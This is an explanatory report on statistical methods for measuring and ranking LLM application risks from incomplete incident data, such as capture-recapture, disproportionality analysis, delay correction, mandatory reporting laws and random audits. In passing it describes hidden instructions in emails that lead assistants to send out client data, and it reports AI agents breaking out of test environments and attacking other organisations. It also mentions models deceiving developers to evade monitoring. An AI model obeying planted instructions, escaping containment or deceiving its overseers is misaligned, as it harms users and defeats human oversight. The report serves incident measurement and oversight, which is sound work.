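The rate still depends on the reporting probability, so two rates are comparable only if this probability is the same for both. Here are invented figures for two email assistants over one year.

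| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded thefts | 30 | 30 |
| Firms using it | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| Emails it read | 300 million | 600 million |
| Thefts per 1,000 firms | 3 | 6 |
| Thefts per million emails | 0.10 | 0.05 |

A and B each have 30 recorded thefts, but B looks twice as risky per firm and A looks twice as risky per email. B's customers receive more mail, which gives strangers more chances to plant an instruction. If the risk is proportional to the number of emails, a firm that expects 60,000 emails a year has a 0.6% chance of a recorded theft with A and 0.3% with B. The twofold difference is uncertain because the counts are small, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.2 to 3.3.

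*The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* (Santoro, 2026) described the same difficulty in hospitals. The denominator could be every output an AI system produces, every decision in which a clinician responds to its recommendation, or every patient visit in which it is active. Each gives a different rate for the same harms.

Changing the denominator can reverse a ranking, as a test of AI agents shows. In *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026), injected instructions succeeded against the model GPT-5.6 terra in 19% of runs and against GLM-5 in 16%. GLM-5 had the lower rate because it read the planted text in only 47% of its runs, compared with 63% for terra. Among the runs in which the agent read the text, the instructions succeeded 33% of the time against GLM-5 and 30% against terra.

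Converting counts to rates can also reverse a trend. Mengesha and colleagues found that reported crashes of self-driving cars in the United States rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025, but the distance driven rose from about 57 million miles to 187 million, so the crash rate fell by about 42%. They had to estimate the 2025 mileage from announcements by Waymo, the largest operator, and from two guesses at its market share, 49% and 68%. Either share alone would still give a lower rate than in 2024.

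LLM applications have no mileage records, so estimates for them are weaker. The same team studied conversations in which Americans sought support from a chatbot about suicide or self-harm. The AI Incident Database had two matching incidents in 2024 and 12 in 2025, a sixfold increase. The team estimated that the number of such conversations grew from 4 million to 12 million, and that the number in which the chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it grew from 2.4 million to 4 million. By these estimates, the harmful share fell from 60% to 33%.

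However, the team calculated the number of harmful conversations by multiplying the total number of conversations by failure rates it derived from OpenAI's tests of its own models. Dividing the result by the total only gives back an average of those failure rates. The apparent improvement therefore depends almost entirely on OpenAI's tests and on the assumption that other companies' chatbots behaved the same way.

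Dividing incident counts by the same number of applications doesn't change the order of risk categories. If a corpus has 60 false answers and 20 thefts from 10,000 applications, the rates are 6 and 2 per 1,000. The order changes only if the categories have different exposures. Suppose all 10,000 applications answer questions but only 1,000 can send data out. The theft rate is then 20 per 1,000 exposed applications, higher than the rate of 6 per 1,000 for false answers. This rate is better for a firm whose assistant can send mail, while the raw count is better for someone who wants the total number of events.

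### What usage data exist

Most published figures count users. The Chinese news report *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (IT之家, 2026) put ChatGPT at 1.2 billion weekly users in November. In *Globalny fenomen. Ponad miliard każdego tygodnia*, TVN24 reported a billion monthly users for Google's Gemini app and warned that weekly and monthly figures aren't directly comparable.

Counting messages comes closer to counting opportunities for harm. Welingelichte Kringen's *Hoe mensen ChatGPT echt gebruiken* reported about 2.5 billion messages a day when ChatGPT had just over 700 million weekly users, or roughly 25 per user per week. At that volume, a failure that happens once in a million messages would happen 2,500 times a day. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) noted that even rare unsafe behaviour is inevitable at this scale.

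Rijo (2026) reported in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* that 28.1% of ChatGPT requests sought practical advice and 4.6% sought help with coding. But OpenAI's usage series covers only individual plans, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), so it would not include an accountancy firm on a business plan.

OpenRouter, a service that connects developers to many companies' models, publishes usage by model and type of task. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, 2026) uses its data to study 100 trillion tokens, the small pieces of text that models process. OpenRouter's *AI Model Rankings* also tracks tool calls, in which a model sends an instruction to another program. Tool calls are a reasonable measure of exposure to excessive agency, but these counts cover only one platform, whose customers may not be typical.

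None of these sources counts how often an application reads text from a stranger while it has access to private files, which is roughly the exposure needed for thefts by hidden instruction. Failed attempts are also hard to count because attackers don't announce them. Mengesha and colleagues studied AI-enabled attacks on large financial firms, where recorded breaches fell from 117 to 50 between two 12-month periods while breaches across the whole sector rose from 927 to 1,300. Without a count of attempts, they declined to say whether the risk had grown.

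Even good usage data wouldn't make every comparison fair. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) notes that the systems must also operate in similar conditions. An email assistant sold mainly to banks probably attracts more attacks per message than one sold to florists, so it could have a higher rate of theft despite better defences.

### Capture-recapture

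Biologists who want to know how many fish live in a lake catch some, tag them, put them back and later catch another batch. The share of tagged fish in the second batch estimates the share of all the fish that they caught the first time. An analyst can do the same with two incident databases:

N = n₁ × n₂ / m

Suppose the first database has n₁ = 200 events, the second has n₂ = 150, and m = 30 are in both. The first database contains 30 of the second's 150 events, or 20%. If it also contains 20% of all events, the estimated total is N = 200/0.20 = 1,000. The two databases together have 320 different events, so they would have missed 680. The 95% confidence interval for the total, which accounts only for chance, is roughly 700 to 1,300.

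*Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) calls this the Lincoln-Petersen estimator and says its main assumption is that every member of the population is equally likely to be captured. The analyst must also assume that appearing in one database doesn't affect an event's chance of appearing in the other, that the total stays fixed, and that the records are matched correctly.

Databases built from the same news reports violate these assumptions. Suppose 1,000 events occur and newspapers report 300 of them. One database includes 200 of those 300, and another independently includes 150. They will share about 100 events, so the formula gives 200 × 150/100 = 300. That is the number of events the newspapers reported, and it excludes the 700 they did not report.

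Copying has a similar effect. If the editors of the second database in the original example add 50 events copied from the first, their list grows to 200 and the overlap to 80. The estimate falls from 1,000 to 500, although the actual number of events has not changed.

Both problems are likely with AI databases. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) describes the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC as drawing primarily on news and trade media. Mengesha and colleagues think the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor probably share many sources. An estimate from any two of these databases is best read as a minimum, but only if incidents are matched reliably between them. If a program finds only 20 of 30 true matches, the estimate rises from 1,000 to 1,500.

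Pairing a vulnerability database with a news database can instead make the estimate too high. Events that get a CVE are often different in kind from events that get a headline, so the two lists may hardly overlap. Lists of 200 and 150 events with three in common would give an estimate of 10,000 events in total.

Nobody appears to have published a capture-recapture estimate for AI incidents. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) reported that AIAAIC had 905 entries and the AI Incident Database had 657 on 5 May 2024, but did not report how many incidents were in both. An overlap of 300 would imply about 1,980 events in total, and an overlap of 100 about 5,950. *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents* uses an official file that links the AI Incident Database to the OECD's monitor, which should make the overlap between those two easier to count.

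A ranking needs a separate estimate for each category, which leaves very few matches per category. If the events and the 30 matches are divided equally among ten categories, each category has 20 events in one list, 15 in the other and three in both, which gives an estimate of 100 events. One more match would lower that estimate to 75, and one fewer would raise it to 150.

### Three or more lists

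Two lists provide three counts: events in the first only, in the second only, and in both. An analyst needs all three to estimate the total number of events and each list's coverage, so the analyst cannot also use them to estimate how strongly the lists depend on each other.

Three lists provide seven counts, which is enough to allow for dependence between each pair. The analyst still has to assume that the dependence between any two lists is the same among events in the third list as among events outside it. The number of events missing from all three is then:

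missed = (all three × A only × B only × C only) / (A and B only × A and C only × B and C only)

Suppose A and B are news databases and C is an insurer's list of claims.

| Where the event appears | Events |
|---|---|
| A only | 120 |
| B only | 80 |
| C only | 60 |
| A and B only | 40 |
| A and C only | 10 |
| B and C only | 12 |
| All three | 5 |

The formula gives (5 × 120 × 80 × 60)/(40 × 10 × 12) = 600 missed events. Adding the 327 in the lists gives 927 in total. An analyst with only the two news databases would have made a lower estimate, 175 × 137/45, or about 533, because those databases tend to contain the same events.

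The third list helps because its events are reported through a different channel. Another news database would mostly repeat what A and B already have. The estimate is also fragile, because each event found by all three lists adds 120 to the estimated number missed. The method cannot account for events that no journalist, insurer or victim would ever record.

Other fields use these methods on records of real events. *Estimating Prevalence of Post-war Health Disorders Using Capture-recapture Data* (2022), motivated by case studies of the 9/11 attacks and of Gulf War survivors, proposed a three-list model that allows for dependence between the lists and for some people being easier to record than others. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) divided incidents into groups, such as time periods or regions, and used several reporting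 systems to estimate the unrecorded incidents and deaths in each. An analyst of AI incidents could group them by risk category in the same way, given enough records.

### Software flaws

Software engineers have used capture-recapture to estimate how many defects remain in a program. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) describes a two-inspector version, which uses the defects that each inspector found alone and those that both found. *Vulnerability Forecasting* (2020) describes a security version, in which one team reviews the code and leaves the flaws it finds in place, and a second team then looks for flaws in the same code. If developers are changing the code quickly, the estimate soon goes out of date.

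There may be no fixed total of vulnerabilities to estimate. Spring (2023), in *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems*, found no reason to believe that the supply of undiscovered flaws is limited in practice. This objection to estimating a total seems especially strong for prompt injection, because people can word a malicious instruction in countless ways. It doesn't apply to incidents in a past year, whose number is fixed even if nobody knows it.

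Another approach is to fit a curve to the number of flaws found over time and estimate where it will level off. *An Independent Validation of Vulnerability Discovery Models* (2012) criticised studies that treated all versions of a program as one application, because the software changed while its flaws were being counted. A hosted language model that its vendor updates every few weeks poses the same problem, and outsiders may not know when it changed.

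### Disproportionality analysis

Drug regulators receive voluntary reports of side effects and rarely know exactly how many people took each drug. They therefore look for drugs whose reports mention a particular side effect unusually often. An analyst of language-model incidents can use the same method, treating products as the drugs and risk categories as the side effects.

| | Data leaks | All other categories |
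|---|---|---|
| Product X | a = 30 | b = 70 |
| All other products | c = 190 | d = 1,710 |

The reporting odds ratio compares the odds that a report about Product X concerns a data leak with the same odds for other products:

ROR = (a/b) / (c/d) = ad/bc

Here it is (30 × 1,710)/(70 × 190), or about 3.9. The usual 95% confidence interval is:

exp(ln ROR ± 1.96 × √(1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d))

This gives an interval of about 2.5 to 6.1. A common rule in drug safety flags a combination if it has at least three reports and the lower end of the interval is above 1. Product X would meet both conditions, so its data leaks warrant investigation.

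The ratio is useful because some kinds of unequal reporting cancel out. If journalists report all of Product X's failures twice as often because it is famous, a and b both double and the ratio stays the same. If data leaks at every product are twice as likely to become public, a and c both double, and the ratio is again unchanged. The ratio is biased only when reporting is unusual for a particular combination of product and failure type, for example because Product X's vendor pays bounties only for data leaks.

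But a high ratio doesn't mean that leaks are common. Suppose Product Y has as many users as Product X and the same 30 reports of leaks, but 570 reports of other problems. Against the same comparison group, its ratio is (30/570)/(190/1,710), or about 0.5. Only Product X gets a flag, because leaks make up a larger share of its reports, even though users of both products report leaks at the same rate.

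The method therefore can't rank risk categories by frequency, and it has practical problems with LLM data. News reports may say only that "a chatbot" leaked something, without naming the product or the model behind it. One publicised leak can also prompt people to report others at the same company. An analyst who tests 50 products in ten categories makes 500 comparisons. With enough reports in each comparison, about 12 would pass the interval test by chance even if no product were unusual.

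### Correcting for reporting delay

Recent totals are too low because some events take months to become public. Insurers face the same problem with claims that customers haven't yet made, and they use past delays to scale up recent counts. The table shows what an analyst might know about breaches at the end of March. We assume that no breach becomes public more than two months after the month in which it happened.

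| Month of breach | Public by the end of that month | One month later | Two months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 10 | 16 | 20 |
| February | 12 | 20 | not yet known |
| March | 9 | not yet known | not yet known |

Between the first two columns of counts, the total for January and February grew from 22 to 36, a factor of 1.64. January's count then grew from 16 to 20, a factor of 1.25. Applying these factors to the incomplete months gives:

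February: 20 × 1.25 = 25

March: 9 × 1.64 × 1.25 ≈ 18

The corrected totals for January, February and March are 20, 25 and 18 breaches, a much smaller fall than the apparent halving in known breaches. The correction can also change a ranking. Suppose a corpus has 12 breaches and 30 false answers from the latest quarter, and past records suggest that 30% of breaches and 90% of false answers become public that quickly. The corrected totals are 40 breaches and about 33 false answers, so breaches now rank first.

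An analyst needs to know when each event happened and when it entered the corpus. *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents* also records when its maintainers added each entry. That date can mislead, because importing an old database in one day would make thousands of well-known events look newly reported.

*Bayesian Nowcasting Data Breach IBNR Incidents* (2024) models data breaches that have happened but have not yet been reported, and examines how reporting delays change over time and differ between incidents. A simpler option is to leave out the latest months. Mengesha and colleagues' program for searching incident databases allows a three-month buffer, which is probably long enough for most incidents involving false answers but too short for breaches that surface years later.

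Delay correction estimates only the events that will eventually become public, so it misses a theft that the accountants never disclose. It also assumes that future delays will resemble past ones, but a new reporting law could change those delays. Suppose 20 breaches happen in a month, and a law raises the share disclosed within that month from 40% to 80%. The corpus will have 16, and an analyst who still divides by 40% will estimate 40 instead of 20.

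### How unequal must reporting be?

Even without knowing the reporting probabilities, an analyst can calculate how unequal they would have to be to reverse the order of two categories. If category A has 120 records and category B has 80, B had more actual events if an event in A is more than 1.5 times as likely to enter the corpus as an event in B. A small difference in press interest could produce that ratio. Publishing the break-even ratio for each pair of adjacent categories would let readers judge which positions in the ranking to trust.

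An analyst who can give a range for each reporting probability can also calculate a range for the number of events. Dividing the number of records by the highest probability gives the smallest plausible number of events, and dividing by the lowest gives the largest. The next table shows this calculation with invented figures for five categories.

| Category | Records | Reporting probability | Events | Possible ranks |
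|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 900 | 15% to 30% | 3,000 to 6,000 | 2 to 4 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 800 | 4% to 8% | 10,000 to 20,000 | 1 to 2 |
| Excessive agency | 450 | 5% to 10% | 4,500 to 9,000 | 2 to 4 |
| Prompt injection | 60 | 0.3% to 3% | 2,000 to 20,000 | 1 to 4 |
| Improper output handling | 50 | 5% to 10% | 500 to 1,000 | 5 |

A category's best possible rank is one plus the number of categories whose smallest possible number of events is above this category's largest. Its worst possible rank is five minus the number of categories whose largest possible number of events is below this category's smallest.

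Misinformation has the most records, but under these assumptions it can't have the most events. Sensitive information disclosure is first or second whatever the true probabilities are, so a security team can act on its position. Prompt injection could be anywhere from first to fourth. An accurate ranking would be a partial order that places information disclosure above excessive agency and misinformation, puts improper output handling last, and leaves the other comparisons open.

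Rank intervals also show which missing fact matters most. If investigators established that at least 1% of prompt injections enter the corpus, there could be no more than 6,000 prompt injections, and information disclosure would certainly rank first. A better estimate for improper output handling would change the ranking only if it fell far outside the assumed range.

The ranges also need evidence. Mengesha and colleagues cited research suggesting that about 4.8% of consumer fraud victims complain to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, an American consumer organisation. They therefore multiplied about 62,000 complaints about one type of investment scam in 2025 by 20 to estimate that there were 1.24 million victims. But the surveys behind the 4.8% date from 2005 to 2017. If the true share were between 2% and 10%, the number of victims would be between 620,000 and 3.1 million.

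An analyst can also give each estimate an uncertainty factor and run simulations. With a factor of 2, a 95% interval runs from half the estimate to twice the estimate. If an analyst estimates 3,000 events in category A and 2,000 in B, with independent lognormal errors (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale), A is larger in about 79% of simulations when both factors are 2, but in only about 60% when both are 10. These percentages depend on factors that the analyst chose. Mengesha and colleagues, who used this approach for trends, acknowledged that they had no formal way to set the factors.

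Trends can be easier to estimate than rankings. If a category's reporting probability is low but stable, it cancels out when an analyst compares one year with the next. It may not cancel out when the analyst compares two categories in the same year, because their reporting probabilities may be very different. An analyst might therefore be able to say which risk is growing fastest without knowing which is most common.

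### Ranking each source separately

A pooled ranking depends on how many records the analyst took from each source. Suppose a vulnerability database and a news database have these records, with no duplicates.

| Category | Vulnerability database | News database | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 0 | 500 | 500 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 300 | 150 | 450 |
| Prompt injection | 150 | 15 | 165 |

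Misinformation ranks first in the pooled data. With half as many news records in the same proportions, misinformation would have 250 records and information disclosure would lead with 375. However, information disclosure outranks prompt injection in both sources, so it would also rank higher in any pool of the two. Ranking each source separately shows which comparisons depend on how many records come from each.

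*The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) kept its sources separate in this way, comparing the risks that developers list in model documentation, the risks that researchers describe and the harms in the AI Incident Database. A language model classified each incident three times, and the team kept the categories it assigned at least twice. The team then calculated confidence intervals for the differences between sources in each category's share. These intervals account only for chance variation, but they help to distinguish real differences in what the sources contain from noise in a small sample.

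Agreement between sources is stronger evidence when they collect their records in different ways. OWASP used three vulnerability databases and AIAAIC, but the three have many records in common. If they rank a category highly and AIAAIC doesn't, that is closer to one source disagreeing with one other than to three disagreeing with one. Even independent sources can be wrong in the same direction. For example, the vulnerability databases and AIAAIC could both miss most prompt injections, though for different reasons.

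### A procedure for analysts

An analyst with a corpus like OWASP's could work through these steps:

1. Write down the question in a fixed form. Mengesha and colleagues use "Among [subjects] that [have an opportunity for harm], how many [events] per [period]?" For the accountants, it could be: among email assistants that read mail from strangers, how many sent out client data on a stranger's instruction in 2026?
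2. Separate incidents from vulnerabilities and demonstrations, remove duplicates, and correct the category totals for classifier errors.
3. Rank the categories in each source separately. Record which pairs have the same order in every source, and treat sources that copy each other as one.
4. Correct recent months for reporting delay, using a separate delay pattern for each category, or leave those months out.
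5. Calculate rates where usage data fit the question. Name the denominator and try at least one alternative.
6. Match events across sources and estimate the missing ones only if the sources find events by different routes. If they use the same news, present the result as a probable minimum.
7. Set a range for each category's reporting probability, explain where it came from, and calculate the possible ranks. Ask someone who disagrees with the expected ranking to propose ranges too.
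8. Pool the sources last, if readers need a single list. Repeat the ranking without each source in turn and publish every version.
9. Leave a category unranked if the evidence is too thin. Mengesha and colleagues abstain when the plausible range for an estimate spans more than a factor of 100, and their program reports no trend if either period has fewer than three matching incidents.

The analyst can also run disproportionality analysis alongside these steps as an early warning. If one product has an unusual share of data leaks, the analyst can ask its vendor for logs before the next ranking.

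## Collecting evidence that depends less on voluntary disclosure

A vendor can refuse to share logs, and a company can refuse to discuss a breach. Analysts then have to make assumptions about events that nobody outside the company has seen. Some ways of collecting data depend less on a company's willingness to talk, though each also has its own gaps.

| Method | What it observes | What it misses | Main bias |
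|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory reports | Events that meet a legal definition | Companies outside the law and events that nobody detected | Companies read the definition in their own favour |
| Confidential reports | Mistakes and near misses that staff choose to describe | People who don't trust the system | Some workplaces encourage reporting more than others |
| Telemetry (usage and security data that a product sends to its maker) | Requests and blocked attacks in one product | Other products and attacks that the detector doesn't recognise | Counts depend on the detector's settings |
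| Decoy systems | Attempts against fake targets | Attackers who pick a particular victim | Automated scanning dominates |
| Providers' threat reports | Misuse that a provider found and chose to publish | Attackers who use other companies' models | Counts depend on how hard the provider looked |
| Random audits | Logs and settings at organisations chosen by lot | Organisations that refuse and logs that no longer exist | Organisations with something to hide may refuse more often |
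| Surveys | What staff know and are willing to tell | Attacks that nobody noticed | Memory and embarrassment |

### What the reporting laws cover

Since August 2025, the EU AI Act has required providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026). Both American laws apply to frontier developers, which have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The American entries in the next table come mainly from AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the Californian law, and Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026).

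| | EU AI Act | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | Frontier developers | Frontier developers whose models operate in the state |
| What they report | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of fundamental rights | Critical safety incidents | Critical safety incidents, with a similar definition |
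| To whom | The European AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | The Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Deadline | Without undue delay | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe an incident occurred |
| If lives are at immediate risk | No separate deadline | 24 hours, to the police or another suitable authority | 24 hours, to the police or another suitable authority |
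| Status in December 2026 | In force | In force | Not yet in force, though developers can already register |

Makers of high-risk systems in Europe, such as software that screens job applicants, will have a similar duty with fixed deadlines, but the EU has postponed its high-risk rules until at least December 2027.

These laws cover very little of what OWASP ranks. In California, a developer has to report the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) or loss of control over a model only if somebody dies or is injured as a result. The other two reportable events are harm from a "catastrophic risk" and cases outside testing where a model deceives its developer to get round monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, from one incident.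 If a criminal used a single hidden instruction to steal a total of $20 million from hundreds of accountancy firms, the loss would be a fiftieth of that $1 billion.

The duty also falls on the wrong companies for this purpose, because the accountants and the vendor of their email assistant both use a model that somebody else trained. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026) noted that buying an ordinary AI application doesn't automatically bring a business under the developer rules. European law is broader because protecting personal data is a fundamental right, but a model's provider may never hear about a tax return stolen from a small firm.

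California may require AI companies to report more kinds of incidents. After agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of test environments and attacked other organisations, Governor Gavin Newsom asked for advice on requiring companies to report such events, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). An expert panel has since recommended wider reporting and a 48-hour deadline, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Wider reporting would reveal more cases of excessive agency, but only at the companies that train the largest models.

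None of the three laws requires the authority to publish individual reports. California exempts them from public-records requests and will release anonymised totals each year, the first due on 1 January 2027. An analyst couldn't match those totals to entries in the AI Incident Database or reclassify the incidents by cause. Members of the public can also report incidents confidentially to the state through Cal OES's California Cybersecurity Integration Center, but they will rarely know what happened inside a developer's systems.

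It is also unclear whether companies will report everything they should. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) pointed out that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The group campaigns for stronger rules, but this criticism seems right. If a developer hides an incident, the state may learn of it from the same news reports that existing incident databases use.

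Experience with data breaches shows how much the wording of a reporting law matters. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) describes research on American states that exempted encrypted data from their breach notification laws. Companies there did not report breaches in which thieves took the encryption key along with the data. In states that closed the loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%. A law that required firms to report "prompt injection" would similarly tempt them to describe a theft as a model error.

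### Why pilots report their own mistakes

In aviation, people report events that would otherwise stay hidden. The Aviation Safety Reporting System has received more than two million reports since 1975. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates American aviation and can penalise pilots and airlines, so it asked NASA, which has no such power, to run the system. NASA removes the details that identify the reporter, and the FAA can't use the report in enforcement, with certain exceptions. The FAA also involved the industry early in the design.

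The number of reports doesn't show how many incidents went unreported. To estimate that, researchers need another source to compare the reports with. One study that Wei and Heim cited estimated that 91% of wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft reached the FAA's systems, although reporting is mostly voluntary. At least ten other sources added to the main one. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of all reports and extra details on another 7%.

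That is very good coverage, but bird strikes are unusually easy to report. Nobody blames the pilot, and a mechanic may find the dent anyway. A theft by hidden instruction is embarrassing for the accountants to report, and an email leaves no physical damage for someone else to find.

The railways copied the aviation model with much less success. NASA runs their confidential reporting system, as it does aviation's, but only 23 of about 800 American railway companies joined, and some later withdrew because they thought it didn't work. So confidentiality alone isn't enough. AI companies compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share technical details, and their staff have few unions like those that help run some of the FAA's other programmes.

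Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, found that voluntary reporting in healthcare had missed incidents and produced data that analysts couldn't compare. In MedWatch, the US drug regulator's reporting system for drugs and medical devices, one analysis estimated that 90% of reports came from device manufacturers under mandatory rules. That figure doesn't measure what share of injuries or malfunctions was reported. If manufacturers knew of 1,000 malfunctions and reported 900, while doctors saw another 10,000 and reported 100, mandatory reports would make up 90% of the database, but it would still lack 91% of the malfunctions.

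Confidential systems can also collect near misses, which are far more common than harmful incidents. In one hospital study, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and less than 1% caused major harm. For LLM applications, near misses would help test the defence effect, OWASP's explanation for the low count of prompt injections. If a bookkeeper deletes a draft containing a stranger's stolen tax return, a near-miss report would record both the attack and the defence that stopped it.

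### Proposals for AI

Dixon and Frase proposed combining three channels for reporting incidents. Companies would have to report certain incidents, organisations outside the mandate could report voluntarily, and the public and journalists could report what they saw. All three channels would use a standard classification. An independent board would investigate the most serious incidents, as accident investigators do after a plane crash.

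The board would probably improve a ranking of vulnerabilities the most, because an investigator with access to the logs can often establish the cause of an incident, which news reports tend to leave out. The separate channels would also help analysts estimate how many incidents are missing, provided that each report carries an identifier showing which incidents were reported through more than one channel.

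Wei and Heim reviewed nine industries and found few reporting systems that both help people learn from incidents and hold companies responsible for them. They suggested a separate system for each purpose. An engineer is unlikely to describe her own mistake to an agency that might fine her employer, so separate systems seem better than a single database with a promise of leniency. However, the review left out attacks by outsiders, so some of its lessons may not apply to security.

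Reports of flaws need a system that vendors share. If a researcher finds wording that takes over one email assistant, the same wording may work on several others built on different models. To report it to each vendor separately, she has to find each company's form and persuade each company that the flaw is real. A shared system would let her file one report in a standard format and send it to every affected vendor. Bieringer and colleagues mentioned a proposal by Cattell and Ghosh for a process like CVE that would judge flaws in AI behaviour, including those unrelated to security.

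Some sharing already happens in private. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, have agreed to exchange information on exploitable flaws, threats to their models and worrying capabilities. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), it is unclear how they use the arrangement. It may well help members repair their models, but it can't inform a public ranking unless the group releases at least the number of flaws in each category.

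### Watching attacks as they happen

Vendors can count attacks without waiting for a customer to complain. The maker of the email assistant could record how many messages it read, how many its filter flagged, and how many led to an attempt to send a file. The number of messages read provides a denominator, which incident databases lack, and the data also include failed attempts.

A blocked message isn't necessarily an attack. Suppose an assistant reads 10 million emails, of which 100 contain a hidden instruction. Its filter blocks 90 of these and 0.1% of the rest, or about 10,000 harmless messages. The vendor could announce that it had blocked more than 10,000 attacks, although fewer than 1% of the blocked messages were attacks. A company that sells filters has little reason to check. A useful telemetry report would therefore include the number of blocked messages that someone had inspected,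 and the number of unblocked ones.

A decoy avoids most of this problem because it has no ordinary users. A researcher could invent an accountancy firm, give it an email assistant and fill its folders with false tax returns. Any attempt to extract a return would be suspicious. She could also set up 200 decoys, switch on a defence in 100 chosen at random and compare the results. If the same kinds of attack succeeded in 30 of the unprotected decoys and 3 of the protected ones, the defence would be the most likely reason for the difference.

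However, decoys tend to miss targeted attacks. They will attract plenty of automated scanning for known flaws, such as a missing login check, but a criminal who wants one particular client's tax return will write to the real accountants. If the decoys received no injections, that would be good evidence that attackers weren't sending them to everybody, but weak evidence about targeted attacks.

AI companies can also see how people use their models. OpenAI regularly reports on malicious uses it has disrupted, naming groups behind influence operations and counting the accounts it banned. These reports show that some attacks are real, and they contain details that no journalist could obtain. But most of the reports concern people who use a model to harm others, whereas OWASP's list covers weaknesses in applications.

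The number of accounts OpenAI bans also depends on how many it investigates, so a rise in bans may not mean more abuse. OpenAI benefits from appearing vigilant and chooses which cases to publish. It could make the figures much more useful by reporting how many accounts it investigated and how it selected them.

### Why a small random sample can correct a large corpus

All of these methods find some kinds of events more easily than others. Selecting firms at random is different because a firm that hides its breaches is as likely to be chosen as one that announces them.

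Suppose 50,000 firms use an email assistant. A public corpus has 80 records of thefts by hidden instruction at these firms and 600 records of false answers that cost somebody money. Auditors choose 500 of the firms at random, search their logs for the past year, and find 40 thefts and 20 costly false answers. They can estimate the total for each category as:

estimated events = events found / share of firms audited

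The auditors found 40 thefts and 20 false answers in a random sample of 1% of the firms, so they estimate totals of 4,000 and 2,000. Thefts are twice as common as false answers in the sample, whereas false answers are 7.5 times as common as thefts in the corpus. The 95% confidence interval for the sample ratio is about 1.2 to 3.4, which excludes 1, so the 60 sampled events are enough to correct the ranking based on 680 public records.

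The corpus is still worth having. Dividing its records by the estimated totals gives the reporting probabilities:

thefts: 80/4,000 = 2%

false answers: 600/2,000 = 30%

If the corpus gained 120 theft records the following year and reporting hadn't changed, the analyst could estimate 120/0.02 = 6,000 thefts without a new audit. The larger corpus may also contain unusual attacks that a sample of 500 firms would miss. The analyst would need to repeat the audit every few years, or sooner if a new law changed what companies disclose.

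Random audits often miss rare events. If one firm in 10,000 suffered a certain kind of attack, a sample of 500 would have about a 95% chance of finding none. Auditors can partly solve this by sampling more firms where the attack is possible. Suppose only 5,000 of the 50,000 assistants can send mail. The auditors could sample 250 of these and 250 of the other 45,000. They would then count each event in the first group as 20 and each in the second as 180, so that the extra sampling didn't distort the totals.

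Refusals are a bigger worry. If 60% of firms without a theft agreed to an audit but only 30% of those with one did, 288 of the 500 firms would take part, and auditors would find 12 thefts instead of 40 (assuming one per affected firm). They would estimate that 4.2% of firms had a theft when the true figure was 8%. That error is serious but much smaller than the error in a corpus that contains one in every 50 thefts.

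Nobody has a complete list of LLM applications from which to draw such a sample. Auditors could instead choose firms from a business register and ask which applications they use, or randomly select customers of each large vendor. Sampling vendors' customers would be cheaper but would leave out firms that built their own assistants.

California's new laws on AI auditing, which weren't written to collect this kind of evidence, require auditors to register from 2029 and to keep their reports for at least ten years. Audits are voluntary, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, although having one can reduce a company's legal liability. Companies that volunteer will probably be better run than average, so their results wouldn't represent the rest. A staff member at METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, told state senators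 that auditors were "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies. The expert panel suggested that the state consider assigning evaluations to auditors. The state could also randomly select some of the companies to be audited.

### Asking about unpublished incidents

A survey costs much less than an audit and can reach more firms. It should cover all incidents, whether or not they became public, and include a question about whom the firm told. Suppose 1,000 randomly chosen firms describe 30 incidents, three of which became public. The estimated reporting probability is then 10%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2% to 27%.

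In a European Commission poll cited by Wei and Heim, consumers who had a problem with a product told the retailer or service provider 81% of the time, the manufacturer 26% of the time and a government agency only 10% of the time. If users of AI products behave the same way, a vendor's complaints inbox will hold far more evidence than any official database.

Firms may lie about embarrassing incidents, even to a researcher who promises secrecy. One standard technique is to ask each respondent to toss a coin in private. Those who get heads answer "yes" whatever happened, and those who get tails tell the truth. Nobody can tell what a particular "yes" means, but about half of the firms will have got heads, so:

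share with an incident = 2 × share answering "yes" − 1

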